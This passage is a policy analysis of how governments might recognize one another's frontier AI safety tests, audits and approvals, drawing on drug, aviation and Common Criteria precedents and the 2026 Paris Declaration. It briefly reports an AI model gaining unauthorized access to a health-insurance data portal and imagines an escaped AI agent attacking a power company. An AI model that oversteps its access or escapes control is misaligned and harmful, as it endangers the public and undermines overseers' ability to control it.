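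Members may also refuse a certificate when they need a product to protect classified information. An earlier text of the arrangement, from Common Criteria, allows them to do so "in respect of that application only". The Japanese ministry could reject the Canadian firewall for its secret network but would still have to accept it for ordinary office computers.

The commitments are fairly weak. Members "should" recognize each other's certificates, but the arrangement is not legally binding. Its practical effect comes mostly from governments' purchasing rules.

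Britain stopped issuing certificates in October 2019 but continued to accept those from other members. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, that demand from British developers was limited, and that running the scheme was no longer a good use of its resources. New Zealand made the same change in 2021. Both countries saved money by relying on others, but the system works only if enough members keep evaluating products. So far enough have, and Poland and Qatar began issuing certificates in 2023.

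### What world trade law says

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage recognition but mostly do not require it. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods, members must seriously consider accepting foreign technical rules as equivalent if those rules achieve the same goals. They must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the tests give as much assurance as their own, so a country can refuse results if it doubts that the foreign laboratory is competent. The rules on food safety are stricter, because the importing country must accept the exporting country's measures once the exporting country has objectively shown that they provide the required protection.

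The General Agreement on Trade in Services is probably a better fit for a model that people use over the internet. It lets a country recognize foreign licenses and certificates for service suppliers, but the country must then give other interested WTO members a fair chance to negotiate a similar arrangement or show that their own system deserves recognition. Canada could recognize Singapore's certificates without recognizing China's, but it would have to give China a chance to make its case. Both agreements also have security exceptions, which governments can use to justify treating some countries differently.

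### Conditions that recur

Two countries can rely on each other's inspectors only if both check for much the same things from one year to the next. Rules for medicine factories change slowly, so a French inspection report from last spring is still useful to the FDA. Computing products and the threats to them change faster. Common Criteria members had a second version of their requirements for drive encryption by early 2019, and were still collecting comments on a draft of the third in November 2025. Certificates now leave the main list after five years, but a product can become vulnerable much sooner. Britain cited the need to respond quickly to threats as one reason for withdrawing.

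An outdated standard can also stay in use for too long. Aviation rules let Boeing assess some parts that the 737 MAX inherited from earlier models against the standards in force when those parts first appeared. Boeing could therefore keep an older cockpit warning system where the latest standards would have required a modern one. EASA later found several weaknesses in the older system.

Peer assessment takes a lot of work, as the FDA's 28 reviews show, but authorities have little reason to trust one another without it. The 1998 medicines annex depended on findings of equivalence and never fully worked. The 2017 version added a schedule and a penalty for missing it. A breast implant scandal showed the danger of recognizing certificates from certifiers who get too little scrutiny. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling implants with industrial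 silicone. A German certifier had approved its quality system, and under EU law that approval was valid in every member state. National governments had supervised their own certifiers, some more strictly than others. From 2013, joint teams from the Commission and other member states helped assess the certifiers.

Authorities also need to exchange confidential information, including trade secrets. In August 2017, shortly before the medicines annex began to operate, the FDA and the EU agreed that the FDA could share complete inspection reports. Regulators that can't get full reports from one authority tend to rely on another. Skerritt and his co-authors found that countries relied mainly on the European Medicines Agency for drug reviews, partly because unredacted FDA reviews were hard to get. In aviation, the missing information about MCAS had far worse consequences.

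The evidence is weaker on whether countries need comparable liability laws. A patient harmed by a medicine that a foreign inspector wrongly passed needs someone to sue. The contents of Lexaris' *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and Canada* list an article on civil liability. But the EU and the United States recognized each other's inspections without first aligning their liability laws. Instead, the EU keeps someone responsible within its borders. A "qualified person" there must make sure that each batch of American medicine has the right certificate, but no longer has to repeat the tests. The Common Criteria arrangement does not compensate a buyer whose certified firewall fails. This may be one reason for its low limit on assurance levels, though members mainly wanted comparable results.

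Finally, a state needs to be able to quickly stop relying on a foreign authority. All of these systems allow that in some form, and EASA did not have to wait for the FAA before grounding the 737 MAX. But the right to stop helps only if an authority is still checking closely enough to know when to use it. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions for dealing with the fault. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day. The aircraft kept flying in Europe for another four months, until the second crash.

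## What a recognition agreement for frontier AI would have to settle

The FDA accepts European inspectors' findings about a medicine factory but decides for itself whether to let the medicine into the United States. Governments that wanted a similar arrangement for frontier AI would first have to choose what to accept from one another. They could accept as little as a test score or as much as a decision to release a model.

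### What one state could accept from another

The table starts with what would be easiest to accept.

| What the foreign body supplies | What the accepting state must trust | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | The institute chose suitable tests, ran them correctly and reported them honestly | Published results and voluntary guidance on methods |
| A finding that an evaluator is competent | Whoever examined the evaluator | Qualifications in the EU's code, but no peer assessment of institutes |
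| An audit report | The auditor's independence and access to company records | Mandatory audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Approval of a safety protocol | The foreign government's view of acceptable risk, and its checks on the company | No approvals of whole protocols |
| A decision to release a model | All of the above, plus the foreign government's concern for people outside its borders | Bills in Congress, and China's filing system, which is mainly about content |

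If Canada agreed to accept British test results, it would also accept the tests' weaknesses. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, as finding that evaluations often fail to predict how models perform in real use. Even if UK AISI ran a hacking test without error, a Canadian hospital might still not know how well the model could attack its systems.

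Recognizing UK AISI as a competent evaluator would commit Canada to accepting its future results, so somebody would have to examine the institute and keep examining it. The United States may develop a way to do this for private evaluators. According to DLA Piper (2026), a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Other countries could accept a federal license as evidence of competence, but no organization holds one yet.

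An audit covers the company's conduct as well as its models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors in Illinois must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's protocol requirements, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The developer keeps the full report but sends state officials only a redacted copy, which it also publishes. A Canadian official who relied on the audit would therefore be trusting a report that Illinois officials might not have read in full.

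Audits also differ in how much confidence they provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes numbered levels of assurance, and for now recommends level 1 for frontier AI as a whole and level 2 for the leading companies. An agreement would have to name the level it requires. The paper mostly assumes developed Western countries and expects its approach to be difficult to extend to China, so American and European governments might reach an audit agreement more easily with each other than with China.

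Recognizing approvals requires a different kind of trust. If the United States approved OpenAI's protocol and Canada recognized the approval, Canada would be accepting an American judgment about how much help a novice may get with a biological weapon. Checking the data would not show whether Canadians agree with that judgment. Recognizing release decisions would require more trust, because Canada would also be relying on American officials to weigh harm to Canadians when deciding whether a particular model may be released.

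### Openings in existing law

The EU AI Act's provision on foreign assessment bodies, Article 39, does not cover frontier models. It allows an assessment body in a non-EU country to do the work of a "notified body", an organization that checks certain high-risk AI systems before sale. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements or ensure equivalent compliance (European Commission, *Article 39*). Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*).

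Under an Article 39 agreement, a Canadian laboratory could check a face-recognition system against the EU AI Act, but it could not certify GPT-6 Astra, because Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models are in another chapter and do not require developers to get a certificate from a notified body. The EU would have to amend the Act before a foreign laboratory could certify a frontier model under it.

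The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more open to foreign testers. It defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organization that does not depend on the developer and is free from its control. Evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and they must promise to protect any trade secrets they see, but they do not have to be in the EU. OpenAI could therefore probably use a test by UK AISI or an American research group to meet its commitment to outside evaluation.

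This makes the foreign test part of the developer's evidence, which the AI Office can still find inadequate. Even full adherence to the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. The code also does not require an outside evaluator if the developer's model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

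The code also mentions the Network, under its former name. When developers list a model's risks, they must consider relevant information from initiatives such as the Network if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. A warning from the Network could therefore influence what a company examines, but a favorable report would not release the company from any duty.

American state laws offer a model for ending recognition. California can accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules but must withdraw that acceptance if the rules no longer qualify, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. In Illinois, compliance with a federal system can replace compliance with the state's law only if the system also includes independent audits and measures against catastrophic risk. Neither state can use these provisions to recognize a foreign system.

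Britain and Canada have come closer to the subject, though not to a recognition agreement. In October 2026 they renewed a partnership from 2024 between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) contains three plans that matter here:

- The two governments will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, which is weaker than a promise to carry them out.
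- They will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". The text does not mention recognizing test results or approvals.
- They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

Britain's May 2026 memorandum with Australia is similar. The Australian Government lists the memorandum's aims as information sharing, joint research and support for the Network. Australia was still setting up its own institute when the government published the list.

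In November, the leaders of nine countries, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris, along with nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A Canadian authority could read this as encouragement to recognize a British standard, but the declaration does not require it to.

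Australia may be the next country to have to decide whether foreign tests count. The day after the Paris signing, its prime minister announced a law that will require all frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The announcement followed a review of AI cyber breaches, which the government had ordered after OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance system. If the law did not specify who may evaluate the models, OpenAI would have good reason to offer a report from UK AISI.

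### A possible agreement

Suppose Australia has passed its law, Britain and Canada have passed similar ones, and the three governments agree to accept one another's tests. OpenAI wants to sell a new model in all three countries, and UK AISI tests it.

Governments would first have to settle the agreement's scope. Cyber capability is probably the best starting point because institutes can grade many cyber tasks automatically, and Britain has already published a joint cyber assessment with the United States. Studies of how much a model helps a novice make a weapon would have to wait for better common methods. The agreement would cover only what a model can do, so each government would still decide for its own public how much ability is too much and what the model should refuse to do.

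The institutes would then agree on minimum tests and how much effort to put into them. They could borrow from the EU's code, under which evaluators receive the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough time to work, with at least 20 business days deemed appropriate for most risks and methods. Some tasks should be the same in all three countries so that officials can compare scores, and others private to each institute so that one faulty task does not mislead everyone. Since tests can become too easy within months, a technical committee would need the power to replace them without a new treaty.

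For peer assessment, Australian and Canadian experts could visit UK AISI, watch an evaluation and repeat part of it. An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 would be well suited to practice because all three institutes could run identical copies. Canada might accept other institutes' results but not issue its own until its institute had a record of running such tests.

Canadian officials would also need the test settings and transcripts, not just a summary. Some of these may reveal trade secrets, so OpenAI's contract with UK AISI would have to allow sharing with the other two institutes. OpenAI might object that every extra copy makes a leak more likely. As a compromise, Canadian experts could read the most sensitive files in London without taking copies.

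Classified tests are harder to fit into the agreement. If UK AISI learned that the model had met the US National Security Agency's secret cyber benchmark, it might be able to tell Canada and Australia through Five Eyes channels, but it probably could not tell Japan if Japan later joined. The members could agree that a classified result counts only as a warning. Canada could then respond to a bad result with stricter conditions, but no member would have to accept a good result that it could not examine.

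Each accepted result would apply to one version of the model. As Samwald and his colleagues note, versions of the same model may have different tools or safeguards. UK AISI's certificate could identify the weights by a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. It would also have to list the tools, safeguards and standing instructions, because these can change the model's behavior without changing the weights. Such certificates would quickly become outdated. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a 20-day review of the first would have taken up much of its time as the company's newest general model.

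If every small update required a new review, the agreement would save little work. The code's rule for similarly safe models could be used to decide which updates need one. Broadly, a new model qualifies as similarly safe if its benchmark scores are no higher than those of an assessed model, within a negligible margin, and there is no other reason to expect materially more risk. But if five updates each raised a cyber score by two points, and OpenAI compared each version only with the one before, the model could gain ten points without a new review. OpenAI would therefore have to compare every update with the version that UK AISI tested, and notify all three governments of the changes.

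Canada would need the right to stop accepting a result immediately and explain why afterward. A newly discovered jailbreak might justify suspending one model's result, while a series of badly run tests might justify suspending recognition of an institute. The agreement would also need a rule for what happens when testing access is lost. If Australia and Canada had been relying on British pre-release tests when the White House intervened in September 2026, all three countries could have lost those tests at once.

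OpenAI would want a right to appeal. Experts from the other two institutes could hear complaints about the science, such as a broken task, and each country's courts could hear challenges to that country's decision. The model might well be obsolete before a six-month appeal ended, so the government's restrictions would have to stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise a company could win by waiting. Canada would need a similar right to challenge a British result it thought too favorable.

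### How much a second review adds

Repeating a review is useful mainly because the second team may catch what the first one missed. If Britain and Canada each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If Canada recognizes the British review instead of doing its own, the chance of missing the flaw is 20%.

When the two teams share only some of their blind spots, the result lies between these figures. If r is the correlation between their mistakes, then

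P(both miss) = 0.2² + r × 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation r | Both miss the flaw | Flaws that only the second team catches, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

Nobody has measured r for national AI institutes, and the 20% figure for missed flaws is also an assumption, but the formula can still help institutes decide when a second review is worthwhile. At r = 0.5, a second review catches half as many additional flaws as it would if the teams' mistakes were independent.

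Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. One simple way to get a correlation of 0.5 is to assume that all reviewers have the same blind spots for half of all flaws and make independent mistakes on the other half. A third reviewer then lowers the joint miss rate from 12% to 10.4%, and more reviewers can never bring it below 10%. A team with different methods would be more useful. Even a small institute that misses 60% of flaws would reduce the joint rate to 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% if its mistakes were independent of the first team's. That is as good as adding a much stronger institute whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the first team's.

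Repeated reviews are also slow and expensive. If ten countries each took 20 business days, one after another, the reviews would take 200 business days, or more than nine months. If they worked at the same time, the developer would have to support ten teams at once. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects developers to resist providing many different forms of access and waiting through rounds of tests that produce the same evidence.

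Reviewers can also raise false alarms. If each of ten independent reviewers wrongly rejected a safe model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A rejection in one country would not necessarily block sales in the others, but the company would still have to respond to it.

Institutes could reduce the burden by specializing. The same paper suggests that one institute might concentrate on models' internal workings while another studied how much models help people with biological tasks. This would let smaller institutes do useful original work, but if only one institute tested for biological risks, no other institute would catch its mistakes. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes separate partnerships with the American and British institutes. The British one includes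 work on how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations, so a second partnership need not duplicate the first.

Two reviews with deliberately different tests therefore seem better than either one review or ten. The other members could rely on both reports and spend their own time on local problems, such as whether safeguards work in their national languages.

### Objections to recognition

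Recognizing foreign test results takes away fairly little of a country's sovereignty. Foreign officials would be deciding questions about the safety of people who cannot vote them out, but Canada, for example, would still set its own limits, and a country that cannot test a model has little control to give up. Many countries are in that position. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos in April, Britain's technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

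The objection is much stronger for approvals, which depend on how much risk a public will accept. A country might also stop testing and lose the people who could judge a foreign report. It could keep some of that skill by retesting a random one in five of the models it accepts. At r = 0.5, this would reduce the average miss rate only from 20% to 18.4%, so the main benefits would be keeping its experts in practice and giving the foreign institute a reason to be careful.

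If one member's approval were enough everywhere, a developer might also take its model to the most lenient member, whose standard would then apply to all. Repeated applications would weaken review even if every member were equally strict. If five institutes each independently miss a flaw 20% of the time, and a developer can keep applying until one of them passes its model, the chance that at least one will miss the flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a single review. To prevent this, the agreement could assign each model to a reviewer, require developers to disclose earlier refusals and let any member reopen a doubtful case. Common minimum tests would also help, but they would not stop a developer from applying to one institute after another until one missed the flaw.

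Home-state favoritism is harder to fix, especially given the American institute's mandate to resist foreign regulation. Canada could ask to place its own experts on the American review team, see the transcripts and choose some of the tests. This would make it harder for American officials to hide a bad result, though they could still classify it or delay the Canadian experts' access. Having Britain review American models would remove the direct conflict of interest, but Britain needs the American government's permission for early access and may be reluctant to offend it.

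### Recognition or reliance

Reliance would let Canada avoid some of these problems, since Canada could ignore a poor report without breaking an agreement. It could start now with any model for which Britain shares its findings, without waiting for British law to provide for approvals.

Full recognition has two advantages. It would assure OpenAI that one acceptable test was enough for several markets, which might persuade the company to give the testing institute longer and deeper access. It would also help countries with very few experts, because even reading a technical report well takes skill. Kenya might prefer to accept British results automatically instead of leaving a tiny staff to judge each one. But Kenya could adopt that policy in its own law, without promising Britain anything, and drop it at any time.

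For test results, reliance is the better choice until institutes know more about one another's mistakes. Canada could collect that evidence by testing some of the same models as Britain and recording any serious flaws it found that UK AISI had missed. It would need a fairly long record. Even if 12 models each had a serious flaw and Canada found none that UK AISI had missed, UK AISI's true miss rate could still be as high as about 22%, since an institute with that miss rate would have a 5% chance of a perfect record.

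## Proposals for common standards and an international body

Britain and Canada could learn about each other's mistakes over a few years. If all ten members of the Network did the same, each would have to assess the other nine, for a total of 90 assessments. The FDA needed about two and a half years to complete 28. If the ten adopted one standard and a joint body checked them against it, ten assessments would be enough.

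A joint body could certify developers or states. Inspectors from the body would need American permission to enter OpenAI's offices to certify the company, and they would see some of its most valuable secrets there. If the body certified the United States instead, they would examine American law and the American regulator, which would continue to supervise OpenAI.

### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed certifying states and called this jurisdictional certification. (Two of the 12 authors worked at Microsoft, and large companies generally prefer one set of rules to many.) The system would have four parts:

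1. States agree on minimum standards for dangers they all share, such as threats to public safety. On other matters, such as privacy, they can keep their own rules.
2. Each state writes the standards into its law and supervises its own companies.
3. An International AI Organization (IAIO) checks whether the law meets the standards and whether officials can enforce it. If so, it certifies the state.
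4. Certified states refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

In one version, states would have to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train large models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's current one, so it would now cover a great many models. Trager and his co-authors expected it to be adjusted over time.

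States with leading developers would keep access to foreign markets, and their own regulators would handle the companies' secrets. States with few experts could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, and would then impose any penalties themselves. Kenya, for example, could get help supervising a start-up in Nairobi, but it could not send inspectors to OpenAI, because only the state with jurisdiction over a company can make the request. Kenya would still depend on American officials to protect it from American models, though the IAIO would have checked that those officials were doing their job.

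Trade restrictions are meant to make states comply, but a country that imposes them also loses trade, so each country would rather leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that impose the restrictions. France, for example, could lose its own certificate if it kept buying from an uncertified state.

### The models in aviation, shipping and finance

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The EU and China have related policies. Countries can also act alone in an emergency. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian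 airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai.

The International Maritime Organization audits countries' oversight of shipping, and ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fail. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examines countries' laws against money laundering and whether officials enforce them, then publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives both bodies as examples of how an AI organization could monitor states.

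These systems seem to change what governments do. Trager and his co-authors report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That does not show that criminals laundered less money, which is very hard to measure. They also note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO probably deserves some of the credit, along with better engines, radar and weather forecasts.

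Certifying a state also reveals little about any one product. The FAA was among the world's most experienced regulators when it approved the 737 MAX, which was later grounded worldwide after two fatal crashes.

AI is much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, which has to land. Suppose Canada and France are certified and China is not. A company in Toronto downloads Kimi K3, uses it to design a pump and sells the pump in France. French customs officers could not tell from the pump which model helped design it. Trager and his co-authors accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls would have to develop further.

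The threat of exclusion is also weakest against the United States, the most important AI supplier. It has no federal law on frontier AI, so it would fail the licensing version of the standards today. Certified countries would then have to stop importing products made with American AI, including a large share of new software, and few governments would accept the harm to their own economies. The system could put pressure on a small country with lax rules, but it could hardly start without the United States.

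### Rivals, secrets and departures

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which makes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) easier to run. They have no equally strong common interest in AI. Chinese officials might use a seat on the IAIO's board to learn what OpenAI can do, and American officials might do the same with Moonshot. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and his co-authors suggest something similar for AI. Reserving seats this way might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would give the most power to the governments with the most to gain from lenient standards.

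Leaving inspections to national regulators keeps most secrets within each country, but the people who set the standards need some of them too. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, a model trained with 10^23 operations could be as capable as one that used to need 10^24, and it would fall below the licensing threshold. To lower the threshold in time, the IAIO would have to know about the discovery, or at least how much computing power it saved. American officials could recommend a lower threshold without explaining why, but China would have little reason to believe them. The IAEA limits access to foreign intelligence to a few staff members, and sometimes to the director general alone. Trager and his co-authors think similar limits would help but not solve the problem.

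Requiring members to restrict trade also makes the system fragile. If a very large market left, the others would have to choose between restricting trade with it and giving up the rule. The strict version of the agreement could collapse if just a few such markets left.

Alternatively, a club of friendly countries could set standards together. They could start sooner and would be more willing to share secrets, but countries outside the club would have less reason to respect its rules. A club could also add stricter standards on top of global ones. World trade law would probably allow either arrangement, since it permits restrictions that protect life, health or national security. Lawyers still debate how far it applies to AI.

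Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Restrictions would focus on advanced chips, which uncertified countries could not import. This is easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with AI, because officials can count chips and stop shipments. It would not affect models that people have already downloaded, and it would have less effect on countries that design or make their own chips.

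*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more skeptical. It recommends that the United States focus on domestic rules and argues that private organizations work across borders more easily than governments. An auditing firm with a federal license could check OpenAI once and give its report to several countries. But the firm could not restrict trade, and each country would still need to decide whether to trust the American license.

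*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) favored an international organization with binding powers but predicted that states would be reluctant at first to give up authority, as they have been so far. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) still left basic questions for future work, including what such a body should decide, how it could verify compliance and what should happen to violators. Verification is especially difficult for an international body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such a body needs quite different things from chip-based monitoring than a domestic regulator does. An American regulator with doubts about a data center in Texas could get a court order and search it, while international inspectors would need the consent of the government they were checking.

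### The Call for Control of September 2026

Governments took up the idea of an international body in September 2026, in more cautious terms. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated September 21, contains the text and first list of signatories. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed, as had the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day.

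The signatories want companies to write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

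The Call leaves unclear who would make the testing mandatory. It addresses this point to companies, and no signatory promises to pass a law, though Australia, which signed, announced its law on independent evaluation seven weeks later. The proposed institution would also be weaker than the IAIO. The Call does not mention certificates or trade restrictions, so a country that failed verification might face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

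The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by September 22. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. The first list of signatories included five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. But it did not include the home states of the leading developers or the two governments whose institutes had done most of the published testing.

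Some critics wanted the signatories to go further. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) urged immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Testing before release would miss models that companies use only for their own research.

### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt on November 9. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the resulting declaration as building on earlier efforts, including the September Call. France had not signed that Call, and several countries that had, such as Germany, Singapore and Kenya, are not on the Paris list.

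The lists of Paris signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and notes that others could still join. The list that the Government of the Netherlands published a day later has nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, because it omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on November 11 that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed. Japan may have joined after the meeting, and Ziegler may have used the earlier list.

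The French and Dutch versions of the text include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

Neither the September Call nor the Paris Declaration is a treaty. The table separates promises from looser statements of intent.

| Document | Provision | Who would act | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| September Call | Testing before release and outside evaluation | Companies | A request; no company signed |
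| September Call | Common standards and shared incident reports | Governments | Intent |
| September Call | An international institution | UN members | Intent to explore the idea |
| Paris Declaration | A common framework for evaluation and risk management | All signatories | Promise, with no deadline |
| Paris Declaration | Non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and a public repository | All signatories | Promise, but the format does not exist yet |
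| Paris Declaration | Compliance with safety standards | All signatories | Promise that depends on what national authorities adopt |
| Paris Declaration | Means to shut down models within the developer's control | Developers | Promise |
| Paris Declaration | Help for independent evaluators | Developers | Promise, only "as appropriate" |
| Paris Declaration | A mechanism for sharing warnings of serious incidents | Governments and companies | Intent to explore whether it would help |

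The promise on test findings would probably help other countries the most. If Britain and Canada published their results in the same format, Kenya could compare them without working out two sets of definitions. The declaration gives the Network a role in making results comparable, but members did not agree on a report template when they discussed one earlier in the year. The exception for sensitive findings is also large, so Britain could still withhold results on biological weapons, as it did in 2024.

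The shutdown promise covers only operations that the developer controls, so a company that publishes its weights, such as Mistral, can sign it. This avoids the problem that open weights pose for the American kill-switch bill.

### What "recognized" commits anyone to

Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". An authority could therefore write its own standards or adopt someone else's. British officials, for example, could recognize an ISO standard, the EU's code or Canadian rules.

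The declaration does not require one country to recognize another's tests, certificates or approvals, even if both use the same standard. If Britain adopted the Canadian rules, for example, British officials would use them to judge OpenAI, but would not have to accept a Canadian finding that OpenAI had complied.

It is also unclear which country's authority counts. OpenAI might have to follow the standards of its home state, or those of every country where it sells a model. If Britain and Canada adopted different limits on hacking ability, the declaration would not settle which applied. Neither the American nor the British institute can impose standards, and in France the rules are enforced by the EU AI Office, which is not an ordinary national authority. The promise therefore added little, when it was signed, to what developers already had to do. It could become important if a country such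 as Britain passed a law, because OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to object to standards after publicly promising strict compliance.

The companies further qualify their promise to support outside evaluators by requiring that support to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If the White House again asked OpenAI to keep a model from UK AISI, OpenAI could agree and still plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

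*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two developers could both follow it while accepting very different chances of a catastrophe. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Google's absence is more surprising than Meta's, since Google had agreed to the EU's code and its main AI laboratory is in London.

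### Washington, Beijing and the G20

According to Butcher, President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Trump also presided over the signing in Washington of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a self-regulation agreement among AI companies. But the June export directive and the September request about British testing show that his administration is willing to control releases when it sees a threat to American security. It has shown much less interest in sharing that control with an international body.

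In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argue that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The tools would make a slowdown possible, but *Pacing the Frontier* does not call for one now.

The United States has talked to China separately. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the US also announced a channel for AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in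 military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

An incident channel between the United States and China could be valuable in a crisis. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, a quick explanation from the US government might keep Chinese officials from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But the channel is only for sharing information, and the two governments have not announced common tests or standards. If they did, other countries would have good reason to pay attention, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

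Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards. Britain had not changed its plan after the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 is a sensible place to try because all six major countries missing from the September Call are members.

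The G20 works by consensus and cannot pass binding rules, but the G7, a similar group, quickly set up the influential FATF once the French and American governments supported it. Burnham would need comparable American support, and he would be asking for it while UK AISI depends on the White House for early access to models. A common format for test results or a shared definition of a serious incident would require little of the United States. The G20 is far more likely to agree on either of these than on a body with the power to declare American regulation inadequate, which would require a much larger American concession.
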